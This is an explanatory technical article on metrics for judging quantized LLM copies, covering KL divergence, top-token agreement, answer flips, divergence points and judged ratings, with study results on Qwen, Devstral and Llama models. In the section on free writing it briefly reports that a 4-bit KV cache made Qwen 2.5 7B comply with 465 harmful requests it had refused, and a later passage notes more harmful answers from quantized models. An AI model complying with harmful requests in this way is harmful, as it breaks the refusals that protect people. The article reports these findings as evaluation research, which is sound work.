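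Ties are more common when small margins are. If ρ is the density of margins near zero and s is the distance between representable logits, about ½ρs of positions will be tied. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's FP16 test, 7.9% of positions had margins below 0.1, a density of about 0.8 per unit. With a step of 0.0625, roughly 2.5% of positions would be exact ties in BF16. At a density of 0.1, as in the earlier Gemma example, the share of ties would be 0.3%. Ties could therefore noticeably affect a reported agreement of 98% or 99%.

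To separate tied tokens, the model's last layer would have to calculate the logits in higher precision. Saving BF16 logits as FP32 doesn't help, because the conversion can't restore the lost digits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) suggests that the last layer is the right one to change. It compared BF16 and FP16 runs of the same model and traced the changed tokens to that layer. In every earlier layer it examined, the two runs had the same leading token for at least 93% of prompts.

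### What a report needs to state

Anyone who publishes one of these numbers should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it:

- the exact versions of both models, the number format of the original, and any text used to prepare the copy
- the software, attention code, GPU type and number, and batch size, which should be the same for both models
- the test text, the length of the inputs, any chat formatting, and which positions count towards the average
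- for KL, the direction, the unit, the number of tokens included and the treatment of missing ones, and the precision of the logits and of the calculation
- the mean together with at least one high percentile, and the rule for ties if agreement is close to 100%
- for benchmarks, losses and gains separately, with the number of questions

The report should also compare two runs of the original model using the same measure, ideally with different batch sizes. Some refusal tests use a nearly unchanged 8-bit copy as a similar control. Agreement of 98% between the original and the changed model means little if two runs of the original also agree on 98% of tokens, but it is evidence of a real change if those runs agree on 99.9%.

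## Do KL divergence and top-token agreement predict benchmark scores?

KL divergence and top-token agreement are good for identifying badly damaged copies of a model, but poor for predicting which of several good copies will score highest. People choosing a quantized model usually have to pick between good copies. Hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, are available for download, and running a full set of benchmarks on each would take far more compute than measuring KL divergence or top-token agreement, which takes one pass over a text file.

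Many people therefore use KL divergence as a substitute. A practitioner's guide, *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026), describes 0.001 to 0.005 nats as very close to the original, 0.01 to 0.05 as typical of 4-bit copies, and anything above 0.1 as a substantial difference. It recommends using these bands to rank copies, not to judge their quality. *G²PTQ* (2026), a quantization method paper, calls KL a reliable proxy for a model's overall degradation and more dependable than accuracy on question-answering tests.

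### Sixty-nine copies of two models

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on public llama.cpp files. They used 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model from Mistral AI, with between 1.9 and 9.8 bits per weight. They measured each copy's KL divergence from the BF16 original on Wikipedia text, then averaged its results on tests of programming, instruction following, tool use, mathematics and general knowledge into a composite score. None of the tests was a long coding-agent run, in which early mistakes can affect later steps.

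The table shows the rank correlation between KL and the composite score. A value of −1 would mean a higher KL always went with a lower score.

| Copies compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Near the original | 0.00 (17 copies) | −0.24 (16 copies) |
| Further away | −0.80 (11 copies) | −0.94 (25 copies) |

"Near the original" here means a KL of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, a range Nikolić and colleagues call the silent zone. The strong correlation over all copies comes mainly from the heavily compressed ones. Almost any measure would detect damage as large as that in the smallest Devstral copy, which had a KL of 3.5 nats and a composite score of 8.9 out of 100, compared with about 70 for the good copies.

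Among the good copies, choosing by lowest KL would often mean choosing a larger copy without getting a better score. An 8-bit Devstral copy with a KL of 0.0008 nats scored 69.6, while a copy half its size with a KL of 0.0286 nats scored 69.7. Among the Qwen copies near the original, the one with the best score had the second-highest KL.

Top-token agreement did no better. Its correlation with the composite score was 0.70 for all Qwen copies and 0.86 for all Devstral copies, but −0.04 and 0.25 for the copies near the original. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants in all, including the median and the 99th percentile of KL, three ways of comparing perplexities, and windows of 8,192 tokens instead of 512. They also measured KL on only the answers in a mixture of chat, code, mathematics and tool-use prompts. For copies near the original, no variant had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either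 direction.

Errors in calculating KL are unlikely to explain this. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* describes PyTorch errors that are worst for the copies closest to the original, but Nikolić and colleagues calculated the main figures with llama.cpp. That program rounds the logits it saves, which would matter for only the few Devstral copies closest to the original.

### Choosing between two models prompt by prompt

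Averaging KL over Wikipedia text might hide a useful signal on individual problems, so Nikolić and colleagues also measured it on the answers that five Qwen copies gave to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. KL was 8% to 22% higher on the problems a copy failed than on those it passed. The difference is real but too small to identify which problems a copy failed.

They also tested whether they could use KL to pick which of two copies had solved a problem. They paired one copy with each of five others and looked only at problems that exactly one of the two had solved, between 163 and 190 per pair. Picking the copy with the lower KL on each problem was right 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. In one pair, the original model had failed 71 of these problems, and on those the method was right 40.8% of the time.

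The same copy appears in all five pairs, so they are not independent tests. Its KL on Wikipedia text was two to eight times that of its partners. If the gap was similar on most programming problems, the rule nearly always chose the partner, and the results mainly show that the shared copy solved slightly more of the disputed problems. The test shows that KL is a poor guide to choosing between these copies, but it provides weaker evidence about KL on individual problems in general.

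### The number of changes and their direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain these results by splitting a change in score into two parts. As before, a copy with G gains and L losses on N questions changes the score by (G − L) / N. Let V = G + L be the total number of answer flips, which they call the volume, and let f = G / V be the share of flips that are gains, which they call the direction. Then G = fV and L = (1 − f)V, so G − L = (2f − 1)V, and

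score of the copy = score of the original + V(2f − 1) / N.

In the earlier 1,000-question example, 57 answers flipped and 27 of them were gains. The direction is 27/57 = 0.474, so the score changed by 57 × (2 × 0.474 − 1) / 1,000, or −0.3 points. With the same 57 flips, the score would have risen by 1.1 points if 60% had been gains and fallen by 2.3 points if 30% had been.

The formula is exact for tests that mark each question right or wrong, but approximate for MMLU and the tool-use test because their official scores average over categories of different sizes.

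KL compares two sets of probabilities without reference to any answer key, so there is little reason to expect it to measure direction. The correlations fit this account:

| Correlation of KL with | Qwen, near the original | Qwen, all | Devstral, near the original | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Direction | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

Copies with a higher KL changed more answers, even among copies close to the original. Among those close copies, however, KL was only weakly related to whether the changes were improvements. When Nikolić and colleagues held the number of changed answers constant, the remaining correlation between KL and the score was −0.35 for Qwen and −0.20 for Devstral, and neither differed reliably from zero.

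Direction does vary with KL divergence once the damage is severe. Light compression mostly changes the original model's low-confidence answers, which can become either right or wrong. Heavy compression also changes its high-confidence answers, which were usually right. If a copy can no longer write working code, its only changes on a coding benchmark are from right to wrong, so its direction is zero.

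*G²PTQ* cites Dutta and colleagues in support of KL as a proxy for accuracy, but the close correlation in their study was between KL and answer flips. The number of flips shows how many answers changed, but not whether accuracy rose or fell. Showing that requires separate counts of answers that became correct and answers that became incorrect, which *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), on compressing mixture-of-experts models, plots for every compressed copy.

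### How strong is the evidence against KL?

The groups near the original are small, so the correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. Both intervals include zero as well as a moderately useful correlation. Nikolić and colleagues note that their failure to detect a signal does not show that the true correlation is zero. The link between KL and volume is also much less certain for Devstral (interval 0.01 to 0.88) than for Qwen (0.75 to 1.00).

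Some weakening was also inevitable, because correlations shrink when we look at only part of the range. The real differences get smaller while the noise in the scores stays the same. KL varies by a factor of more than 4,000 across all the Devstral copies, but only about 33 among those near the original. The fall in correlation from −0.86 to −0.24 therefore doesn't show that KL works differently at small values.

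A more serious problem is that Nikolić and colleagues defined the silent zone as a range of KL in which the correlation with the score is not statistically significant. The lack of a significant correlation there is therefore partly a result of the definition.

They therefore repeated the analysis with a boundary that doesn't depend on KL, and counted a copy as near the original if it kept at least 99% of the original's composite score. The correlation was −0.07 for 18 Qwen copies and −0.23 for 22 Devstral copies. This removes the circularity, but it restricts the range of scores instead of the range of KL, and that also weakens a correlation. They then varied the limit:

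| Largest loss allowed | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1.0% | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| 1.5% | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| 2.0% | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| 2.5% | −0.55 | −0.47 |

The correlation becomes statistically significant at 2.0% for Devstral and 2.5% for Qwen. KL therefore becomes gradually more predictive as the group includes worse copies. For someone who could accept a loss of 2% to 3%, KL would help somewhat in avoiding the worse copies.

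Two benchmarks are exceptions. Among the Qwen copies near the original, KL had a correlation of −0.51 with GSM8K-V scores when the model reasoned at length before answering, and −0.54 with MMLU scores. GSM8K-V presents school mathematics problems as pictures. Nikolić and colleagues mention only GSM8K-V as an exception, although their table marks both correlations as significant. With 16 combinations of model and benchmark, chance alone would produce about one such result.

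The MMLU result is hard to interpret. Qwen was prompted to give only the letter of its answer but often started reasoning instead, and the scoring software then failed to find the answer. Across all 28 copies, those with a higher KL tended to score better on MMLU. Nikolić and colleagues left MMLU out of Qwen's composite score because the original model had the same formatting problem.

For GSM8K-V, they suggest that one changed token can ruin a mathematical solution, whereas many different programs can solve the same programming problem. Results on the other mathematics tests don't support this. On ordinary GSM8K, the correlation near the original model was 0.11 for Qwen and −0.05 for Devstral, and on MATH-500 it was 0.30 for Devstral.

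All four researchers also work for ByteShape, which publishes quantized models such as *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*. ByteShape made 10 of the 28 Qwen copies and 8 of the 41 Devstral copies in the study, as well as the copy that appears in every pair of the LiveCodeBench test. It has an interest in the conclusion because its Qwen copies tend to have a higher KL divergence than competitors' copies of similar size. At about 4.2 bits per weight, two of its copies had 0.050 and 0.058 nats, compared with 0.033 for a competing copy.

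These two copies have the highest KL in the Qwen group near the original, and one of them has the group's best score. Removing them changes the correlation from 0.00 to about −0.28 across the remaining 15 copies, which is still not significant. The Devstral result doesn't have this problem, since none of the 16 copies near the original came from ByteShape. Nikolić and colleagues list every copy's KL and composite score, so others can check the main correlations.

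### Accuracy below 0.01 nats

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, by Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, is more favourable to KL. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and finding facts in long texts. All six kept their original accuracy as long as KL stayed below about 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy fell, and mathematics and programming were among the most sensitive tasks. Larger models reached a higher KL before their accuracy fell.

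For lightly compressed copies, they describe the decline as a straight line:

share of the original's accuracy that remains ≈ 1 − α × KL.

The slope α depends on the model, and testing one compressed copy is enough to estimate it. For example, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B made with QTIP had a KL divergence of 0.0172 nats and kept 97.94% of the original's accuracy. This gives α = 0.0206 / 0.0172 = 1.2, so keeping 99% of the accuracy would require a KL divergence of at most 0.0083 nats. The line is unreliable for heavier compression. For a 3-bit copy with a KL divergence of 0.051 nats, it predicts 93.9%, but the copy kept 96.0%.

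Helcig and colleagues use the formula to find the smallest copy that meets each of two standards. A copy is task-lossless if its benchmark scores stay within the variation between sampled runs of the original, which in practice means at least 99% of the original's accuracy. A copy is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are almost the same as the original's. Their method for dividing bits among layers produced task-lossless copies of four models at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, but needed 5.0 to 6.6 bits to make them distribution-lossless.

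Helcig and colleagues measure the stricter standard with the expected acceptance rate, which is the chance that speculative decoding accepts a sampled token. This rate equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, and the standard requires it to be at least 99%. They count only the original model's ten most probable tokens, so their figures are slightly too low.

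The expected acceptance rate is the highest possible agreement between two models' sampled tokens, reached when their random draws are coordinated as well as they can be. A rate of 99% therefore does not mean that two sampled texts will agree on 99% of their tokens. At position A in the three-token example, the rate is 88%, but the two models would choose the same token only 36% of the time if they drew independently. Two independent draws from the original model would match 38% of the time.

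Benchmark scores can miss differences between copies that meet the two standards. Helcig and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and its copies solve 1,319 GSM8K problems three times each. The task-lossless copy, at 4.72 bits, wrote on average 2.2% more reasoning before its answer than the original, but was just as accurate. The distribution-lossless copy, at 5.70 bits, wrote the same amount as the original. The smaller copy therefore takes slightly more computation per problem than its accuracy and size suggest.

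### How far both studies can be right

The studies agree that KL can't rank the closest copies by accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found this, and it also follows if accuracy doesn't change below 0.01 nats. Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for such comparisons. In two pairs of their copies, the one less faithful to the original scored slightly higher. Their Qwen3-8B copy at 5.70 bits kept 99.3% of the original's accuracy, and the one at 4.72 bits kept 100.3%. Of two 4-bit copies of Llama 3.3 70B, the one with a KL of 0.0150 nats kept 99.5% and the one with a KL of 0.0244 nats kept 99.9%.

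The studies seem to conflict between about 0.01 and 0.06 nats, where one finds a steady decline and the other finds no reliable relation. There could be a decline in that range that is too small to detect. In Nikolić and colleagues' scores, Devstral copies with a KL between 0.1 and 0.3 nats averaged about 4 points lower than copies near the original. If scores fall linearly with KL, that is 19 points per nat. The copies near the original differ in KL by at most 0.026 nats, so KL would account for a difference of only about half a point among them.

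Scores can differ much more between copies with the same KL. Two publishers made 6-bit copies of Devstral in the same format, both with 6.56 bits per weight and a KL of 0.0027 nats. One scored 71.1 and the other 69.7. This 1.4-point gap is two-thirds of the range of scores among the 16 copies near the original and nearly three times what the straight line would produce.

Gaps like this are expected with short benchmarks. HumanEval, one of the programming tests, has only 164 problems. If 5% of the answers flip and gains and losses are equally likely, the standard error of the change in score is √(0.05/164), or about 1.7 percentage points. Averaging several benchmarks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. No metric could predict the part of a score due to chance, so Nikolić and colleagues' result reflects the limits of benchmarks as well as those of KL.

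This explanation works less well for Qwen. By the same calculation, the range of KL divergence among the copies near the original should produce a score difference of about 1.1 points, and the scores in that group span 2.4 points. Seventeen copies should probably have shown some correlation, but it was zero. Without ByteShape's two copies the correlation is −0.28, which is closer to what a straight line would predict, but excluding them after seeing the results is not a fair test.

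The 0.01-nat limit also can't be applied directly to figures from other reports. Helcig and colleagues measured KL on their own sample texts and counted only ten tokens per position, whereas Nikolić and colleagues' main figures use Wikipedia text and the whole vocabulary. Felicio showed that the same KL can correspond to very different numbers of changed tokens on different texts. Read cautiously, both studies suggest that a high KL is good evidence of damage among quantized copies of one model, and that below a certain level, which differs between models and test texts, reducing KL further has no visible effect on scores.

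### Equal divergence, very different scores

Both studies average over several benchmarks, which hides differences between tasks. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that, under compression, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends only on which option the model ranks first. Compression can make every option less probable by the same factor, which worsens perplexity but leaves the answer the same. It can also change the probabilities just enough to reverse the top two options, which changes the answer but barely affects perplexity.

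A single number can't show which ability a compressed model has lost. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed models on financial tasks. Ranking the compression methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the same order as ranking them by text classification, but not by answers to questions that involve numbers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests. A model pruned with Wanda lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions but kept much more of its ability to classify texts.

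KL can fail to predict accuracy even when it is measured on the task's own text. Felicio compares two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B. One was made by deleting the smallest weights, and the other with Wanda, which also takes into account the size of each weight's inputs. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K solutions and nearly the same token flip rate, but the first lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the Wanda copy gained 4.8.

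Chance might explain the small gain, but not the 38-point gap between the two copies. They changed about the same number of tokens, so they must have differed in which tokens they changed or in how they continued after a change. The divergence was also well above the level at which Helcig and colleagues found accuracy starts to fall. Nikolić and colleagues' 69 copies were all quantized, so KL's success in detecting the damaged ones may not carry over to comparisons between pruning methods.

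## What do per-token metrics miss when a model writes freely?

When a model writes freely, one different token changes the context for every later prediction. In an example from *Precision on Demand*, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, was solving a school mathematics problem and had written "We are told that a candle". At 8 bits it continued with a formatting mark for bold type, and at 4 bits with "melts", so the rest of each solution built on a different sentence. Under teacher forcing, top-token agreement and KL divergence count the change after "candle" once and don't measure its effect on the text that follows.

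### How soon two replies diverge

Under greedy decoding, two models' replies are identical until the first position where their top tokens differ. If the top tokens agree at a fraction a of positions, and agreement at each position is independent of the others, the probability that the replies are identical for n tokens is aⁿ.

| Top-token agreement | Median position of first difference | Identical 100-token replies | Identical 500-token replies |
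|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 35 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% | almost none |

Real differences aren't independent, because some replies contain many and others none. Suppose half of the replies contain no differences and the other half differ at 2% of positions. Overall agreement is still 99%, but 57% of 100-token replies and 50% of 500-token replies now stay identical.

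Replies can also diverge sooner than the formula predicts if differences tend to come early. In *Precision on Demand*, the 4-bit version chose a different top token at 3.79% of 36,724 positions. If these differences were spread evenly, half of the replies would have diverged by the 18th token. When the 4-bit version ran freely, all 150 replies diverged, and the median first difference came at about the second token. The differences probably came so early because a solution can open in many equally good ways.

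A change in an early token can determine the rest of the reply. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 4-bit cache made Qwen 2.5 7B comply with 465 harmful requests that it had refused, and all 465 replies differed from the original refusals at the first token.

### Adding up KL divergence over a reply

KL divergence adds up exactly over a reply, whether or not the positions are independent. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio between two models' probabilities for the reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over replies sampled from the original gives the chain rule:

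KL of whole replies = Σₜ E[ KL at position t ],

where E averages over the beginnings that the original writes. Suppose positions A and B in the three-token example formed a two-token reply, and the probabilities at B did not depend on the token at A. The reply's divergence would be 0.032 + 0.072 = 0.104 nats.

At 0.03 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token reply is 15 nats. A typical reply from the original is then e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as probable under the original as under the copy. Anyone who could calculate both probabilities could almost always tell which model wrote the reply.

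A model's numerical precision is hard to detect from its text alone. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a 16-bit model to tell whether a text came from its own 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version. The model couldn't do this from single texts. When shown two texts side by side, it recognised 4-bit output more often than chance, but it couldn't tell 8-bit from 16-bit.

The chain rule for KL divergence requires text sampled from the original model, so multiplying a per-token average over Wikipedia articles by the length of a reply doesn't generally give the divergence for the whole reply. KL divergence measured on the original's text also gives little weight to anything that only the copy tends to write, such as endless repetition.

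A copy might also stray further from the original as its own text accumulates. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, checked this for a 3-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The overlap between the two models' next-token distributions (one minus their total variation) was the same to three decimals on the copy's own replies as on the original's. Disagreement per token therefore did not grow for this copy, although the quality of its replies fell.

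### The first divergent token

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, made an early attempt to measure when a copy's reply departs from the original's. The original continues a prompt by greedy decoding, and the copy then reads this continuation under teacher forcing. If xₜ is the original's token at position t of the continuation,

first divergent token = (smallest t at which argmax qₜ ≠ xₜ) − 1.

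This metric counts the tokens the two models share before their first difference, or the full length of the continuation if they never differ. Like perplexity, it takes a single pass over the text to compute. A companion metric, the share of divergent tokens, is the token flip rate on the original model's own output.

Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two models can have almost equal perplexity and still differ at every greedy choice. If the top two tokens are nearly tied at every position, tiny changes can reverse them all. Perplexity on the original's own output is more informative. When the copy prefers another token, it gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the total negative log probability. Therefore

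token flip rate ≤ ln(copy's perplexity on the original's output) / ln 2.

If the perplexity is 1.05, the flip rate is at most 7%. A high perplexity doesn't imply many flips, because even an exact copy has a high perplexity on text where the original spread its probability over several tokens.

They then used three criteria to choose which of Llama 2 7B's weight matrices to quantize, converting either 150 matrices to 8 bits by plain rounding or 16 to 4 bits with GPTQ.

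| Matrices quantized | Criterion | Shared tokens before first difference | Perplexity (original 5.472) | Benchmark average (original 50.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 8 bits | Perplexity | 46.3 | 5.500 | 50.72 |
| 150 to 8 bits | Perplexity on original's output | 54.1 | 5.490 | 50.75 |
| 150 to 8 bits | First divergent token | 71.7 | 5.489 | 50.75 |
| 16 to 4 bits | Perplexity | 45.0 | 5.511 | 49.91 |
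| 16 to 4 bits | Perplexity on original's output | 137.0 | 5.476 | 50.02 |
| 16 to 4 bits | First divergent token | 205.0 | 5.475 | 50.13 |

As expected, selecting by first divergent token gives the longest shared text. Copies with almost equal perplexity and benchmark scores can still diverge from the original at very different points. Deiseroth and colleagues take this to mean that benchmarks miss real degradation, but the figures are equally consistent with the copies that share more text being more faithful to the original and no more capable.

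### Which changes matter

Sampling shows most clearly that text can differ without being worse. Migdał calculated in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?* that two tokens drawn independently from the same 16-bit model at temperature 1 would match 48.5% of the time. Two sampled replies from one unchanged model therefore usually diverge within a few tokens.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* compares two ways of rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits. Symmetric rounding centres the range of available weight values on zero, while asymmetric rounding fits the range to the weights. Symmetric rounding flipped more tokens than asymmetric rounding, up to three times as many where the original's predictions were most certain. On MMLU-Pro, where a single token decides each answer, symmetric rounding kept 82.5% of the original's accuracy, against 88.4% for asymmetric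 rounding. But when answers were sampled, symmetric rounding's average benchmark scores stayed high despite the extra flips.

Greedy replies can also diverge without changing whether the answer is correct. In *Precision on Demand*, all 150 of the 4-bit solutions differed from the 8-bit ones, but in 111 cases the two were both right or both wrong. Of the other 39, 26 went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 64.0% to 55.3% (p = 0.053).

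Most token flips occurred where the choice was close, with 94% of them in the 15% of positions with the smallest margins. When the model recomputed roughly those positions at 8 bits, it solved 66.0% of the problems. That was the best of ten configurations on a small sample, so the apparent gain over the 8-bit version is probably luck. Still, the result suggests correcting a small share of uncertain choices can recover most of the lost accuracy.

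Kaplan replaced individual tokens with plausible alternatives to see whether the outcome changed. Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence was almost the same for digits (0.999) and punctuation (0.989). Top-token agreement counts both kinds of replacement equally, although replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time and replacing a punctuation mark changed it 3.3% of the time.

When a model reasons at length, a changed word can alter the length of the reply as well as the answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model with its 3-bit AWQ copy on MATH-500. KL divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can take a new direction. The 3-bit copy wrote more of these words relative to mathematical content. An extra "Wait" can start another round of checking that the original model would have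 skipped, although the word itself isn't an error.

### Do answer flips predict judged quality?

Dutta and colleagues argue that answer flips on MMLU are a reasonable substitute for judging free text. They tested this on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the replies out of ten. The table gives their results for two of the five models.

| Version | Llama 2 70B: MMLU flips | Llama 2 70B: MT-Bench | Llama 2 13B: MMLU flips | Llama 2 13B: MT-Bench |
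|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 7.43 | – | 6.52 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 0.3% | 7.23 | 0.4% | 6.52 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 3.3% | 7.06 | 3.4% | 6.54 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 3.7% | 7.00 | 8.7% | 6.86 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 4.1% | 6.94 | 6.4% | 6.44 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 4.3% | 6.80 | 6.5% | 6.46 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 5.7% | 7.02 | 8.1% | 6.81 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, scores mostly fall as flips rise, but the copy with the most flips scores higher than three copies with fewer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the two copies with the most flips score higher than all the other copies and the original.

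The rank correlation between flips and MT-Bench score, calculated from Dutta and colleagues' tables, is −0.66 for Llama 2 70B and −0.60 for both Yi models. It is −0.20 for Llama 2 7B and +0.54 for Llama 2 13B. With five or six copies per model, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

Dutta and colleagues limit their claim to the larger models and attribute the gains among the smaller ones to noise in GPT-4's ratings. But the same noise would affect the larger models' ratings. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 2 70B flipped only 0.26% of its MMLU answers, yet GPT-4 rated it 0.21 points below the original. Either a gap that size can arise by chance, or MMLU flips missed a real loss. Both possibilities weaken the case for using flips as a substitute for such ratings.

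All eleven copies of the two largest models scored below their originals. This is weaker evidence of harm than eleven independent comparisons would be, because the copies of each model share one original score, and an unusually good set of replies from the original would make every copy look worse. The losses were larger in the second turn of the conversation. Under 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 2 70B's score fell by 0.29 points in the first turn and 0.96 in the second. The model often has to revise its first answer in the second turn, so earlier changes may carry over.

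Dutta and colleagues also read the replies of Llama 2 70B and its two bitsandbytes copies, and describe similar problems in ten of about 30 questions. The 4-bit copy failed to begin a story with the sentence it was given. When asked what happens if a satellite in a circular orbit slows down, the original replied that its orbit becomes larger and takes longer. The 8-bit copy replied that a smaller orbit takes longer, and the 4-bit copy that it takes the same time. Both copies' answers contradict the physics of orbits. A score of 7.0 doesn't describe these errors. But Dutta and colleagues selected the examples because they showed degradation, and concede that their reading is subjective. Their reading can't show how often the original would make similar mistakes.

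Their tests with checkable answers avoid the judge. GSM8K requires a worked solution, while TriviaQA asks for a short fact.

| Model and version | GSM8K: accuracy change (points) | GSM8K: flips | TriviaQA: accuracy change (points) | TriviaQA: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit | −0.3 | 14.3% | −0.2 | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | −2.1 | 18.5% | −1.2 | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, 8-bit | −0.7 | 12.5% | −0.1 | 2.1% |
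| Llama 2 70B chat, 4-bit | +0.9 | 18.3% | −1.3 | 4.7% |

Dutta and colleagues attribute the contrast to difficulty, since easier questions generally have wider margins. Length is another likely cause, because a worked solution gives the copy many more chances to diverge from the original, but the comparison can't separate the two. Some of the GSM8K flips may also be noise, since Kübler and colleagues found that long mathematical answers flip even between two runs of an unchanged model.

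### What a sound judged comparison needs

Kaplan's study shows how to measure the noise that makes the MT-Bench results hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each reply from 1 to 7 without being told which version had written it. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan sampled the original twice and subtracted the average of its two ratings from the copy's rating. In a pilot with only one reply from the original, half of the variance in the copies' scores was shared by all copies on the same prompt. Adding a second reply from the original reduced that share to 12%.

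The two original replies also provide a control, because their true average difference is zero. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.08. Across single prompts, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.94, while repeat ratings of the same text varied by only 0.26. Most of the noise therefore came from variation in the model's replies, so a better judge would hardly reduce it.

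Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty in the average score. A copy's score relative to the original had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the 95% interval for the average over n prompts is about ±1.96 × 0.84 / √n, or ±0.11 points for 220 prompts and ±0.18 for 80. MT-Bench uses a different scale, but with 80 questions and one set of replies from each version, its small differences deserve little weight.

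Kaplan decided in advance that a copy would count as equivalent if its 90% interval lay within 0.3 points of zero. This rule guards against calling a copy harmless just because the test was too small to detect a loss.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NF4) | +0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.04) |
| 3-bit (HQQ) | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

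The 4-bit copies of both models were equivalent to their originals, and the 3-bit copies were clearly worse. Kaplan also tested speculative decoding, which shouldn't change quality, and measured +0.05 for Qwen and −0.14 for Llama. The Llama result is just outside what chance would explain, so an apparent loss of that size can come from the test software.

The judge gave the original Qwen model the top rating on every arithmetic problem, so a copy could only match it or score lower. Checking the final answers works better for these problems. On harder problems with known answers, the judge's ratings followed correctness well, averaging 6.07 for right answers and 2.45 for wrong ones.

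Pairs are another way to avoid vague ratings. Migdał had each of more than 20 quantized copies of Qwen3.6 27B draw a pelican on a bicycle. One drawing per copy showed little, because the differences looked like the luck of the draw. In July 2026 Migdał repeated the test with five drawings per copy, and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the better drawing in blind pairs. The scores came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which a copy that is Δ points ahead wins with probability

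1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The judge couldn't reliably tell the copies with 4 or more bits from the original. The smallest 2-bit copy was about 3 points behind and lost roughly 19 of every 20 comparisons. Five drawings reduce sampling noise, but they all come from one prompt, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Judges comparing pairs of replies are noisy too. Yagubyan (2026), cited by Kaplan, repeated each comparison 50 times and found that the preferred reply changed on 13.6% of trials on average. An evaluator should therefore present each pair in both orders and include pairs in which both replies come from the original model. Small preferences also take many pairs to detect. If the original's reply is better in 55% of pairs, an evaluator needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 200 if it is better in 60%.

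Blind comparisons by people are still rare. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), human raters ranked replies from several German-language models in a counselling exercise, and the 4-bit copies remained competitive. The study was mainly about choosing a model, so it offers limited evidence on compression. Kaplan reviewed 32 judged replies by hand and disputed none of the ratings. That is reassuring, but 32 replies are far too few to test small differences.

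Human judgments can also show that automatic measures understate or overstate the harm from quantization. Kaplan reports that Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that automatic metrics understate this harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, compared with human ratings. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, the rise in harmful answers was half to two-thirds as large when two people labeled the answers as when a keyword detector did.

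### Token agreement against judged quality

Kaplan also used the ratings to test whether token-level similarity predicts the quality of a reply. For each reply from the 3-bit copies, Kaplan measured similarity as one minus the average total variation from the original and compared it with the loss in rating. The rank correlation was only 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama. Sampling noise lowers these correlations, but judging by the spread of the scores, a perfect predictor would still reach about 0.7 for Qwen.

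The measure also ranked several kinds of text in the wrong order of quality loss. The 3-bit Qwen copy differed from the original more in English prose than on hard problems, but its ratings fell by only 0.46 points in prose, compared with 1.11 on the hard problems. A different word is often just as good in prose, but in a calculation it is often a wrong number.

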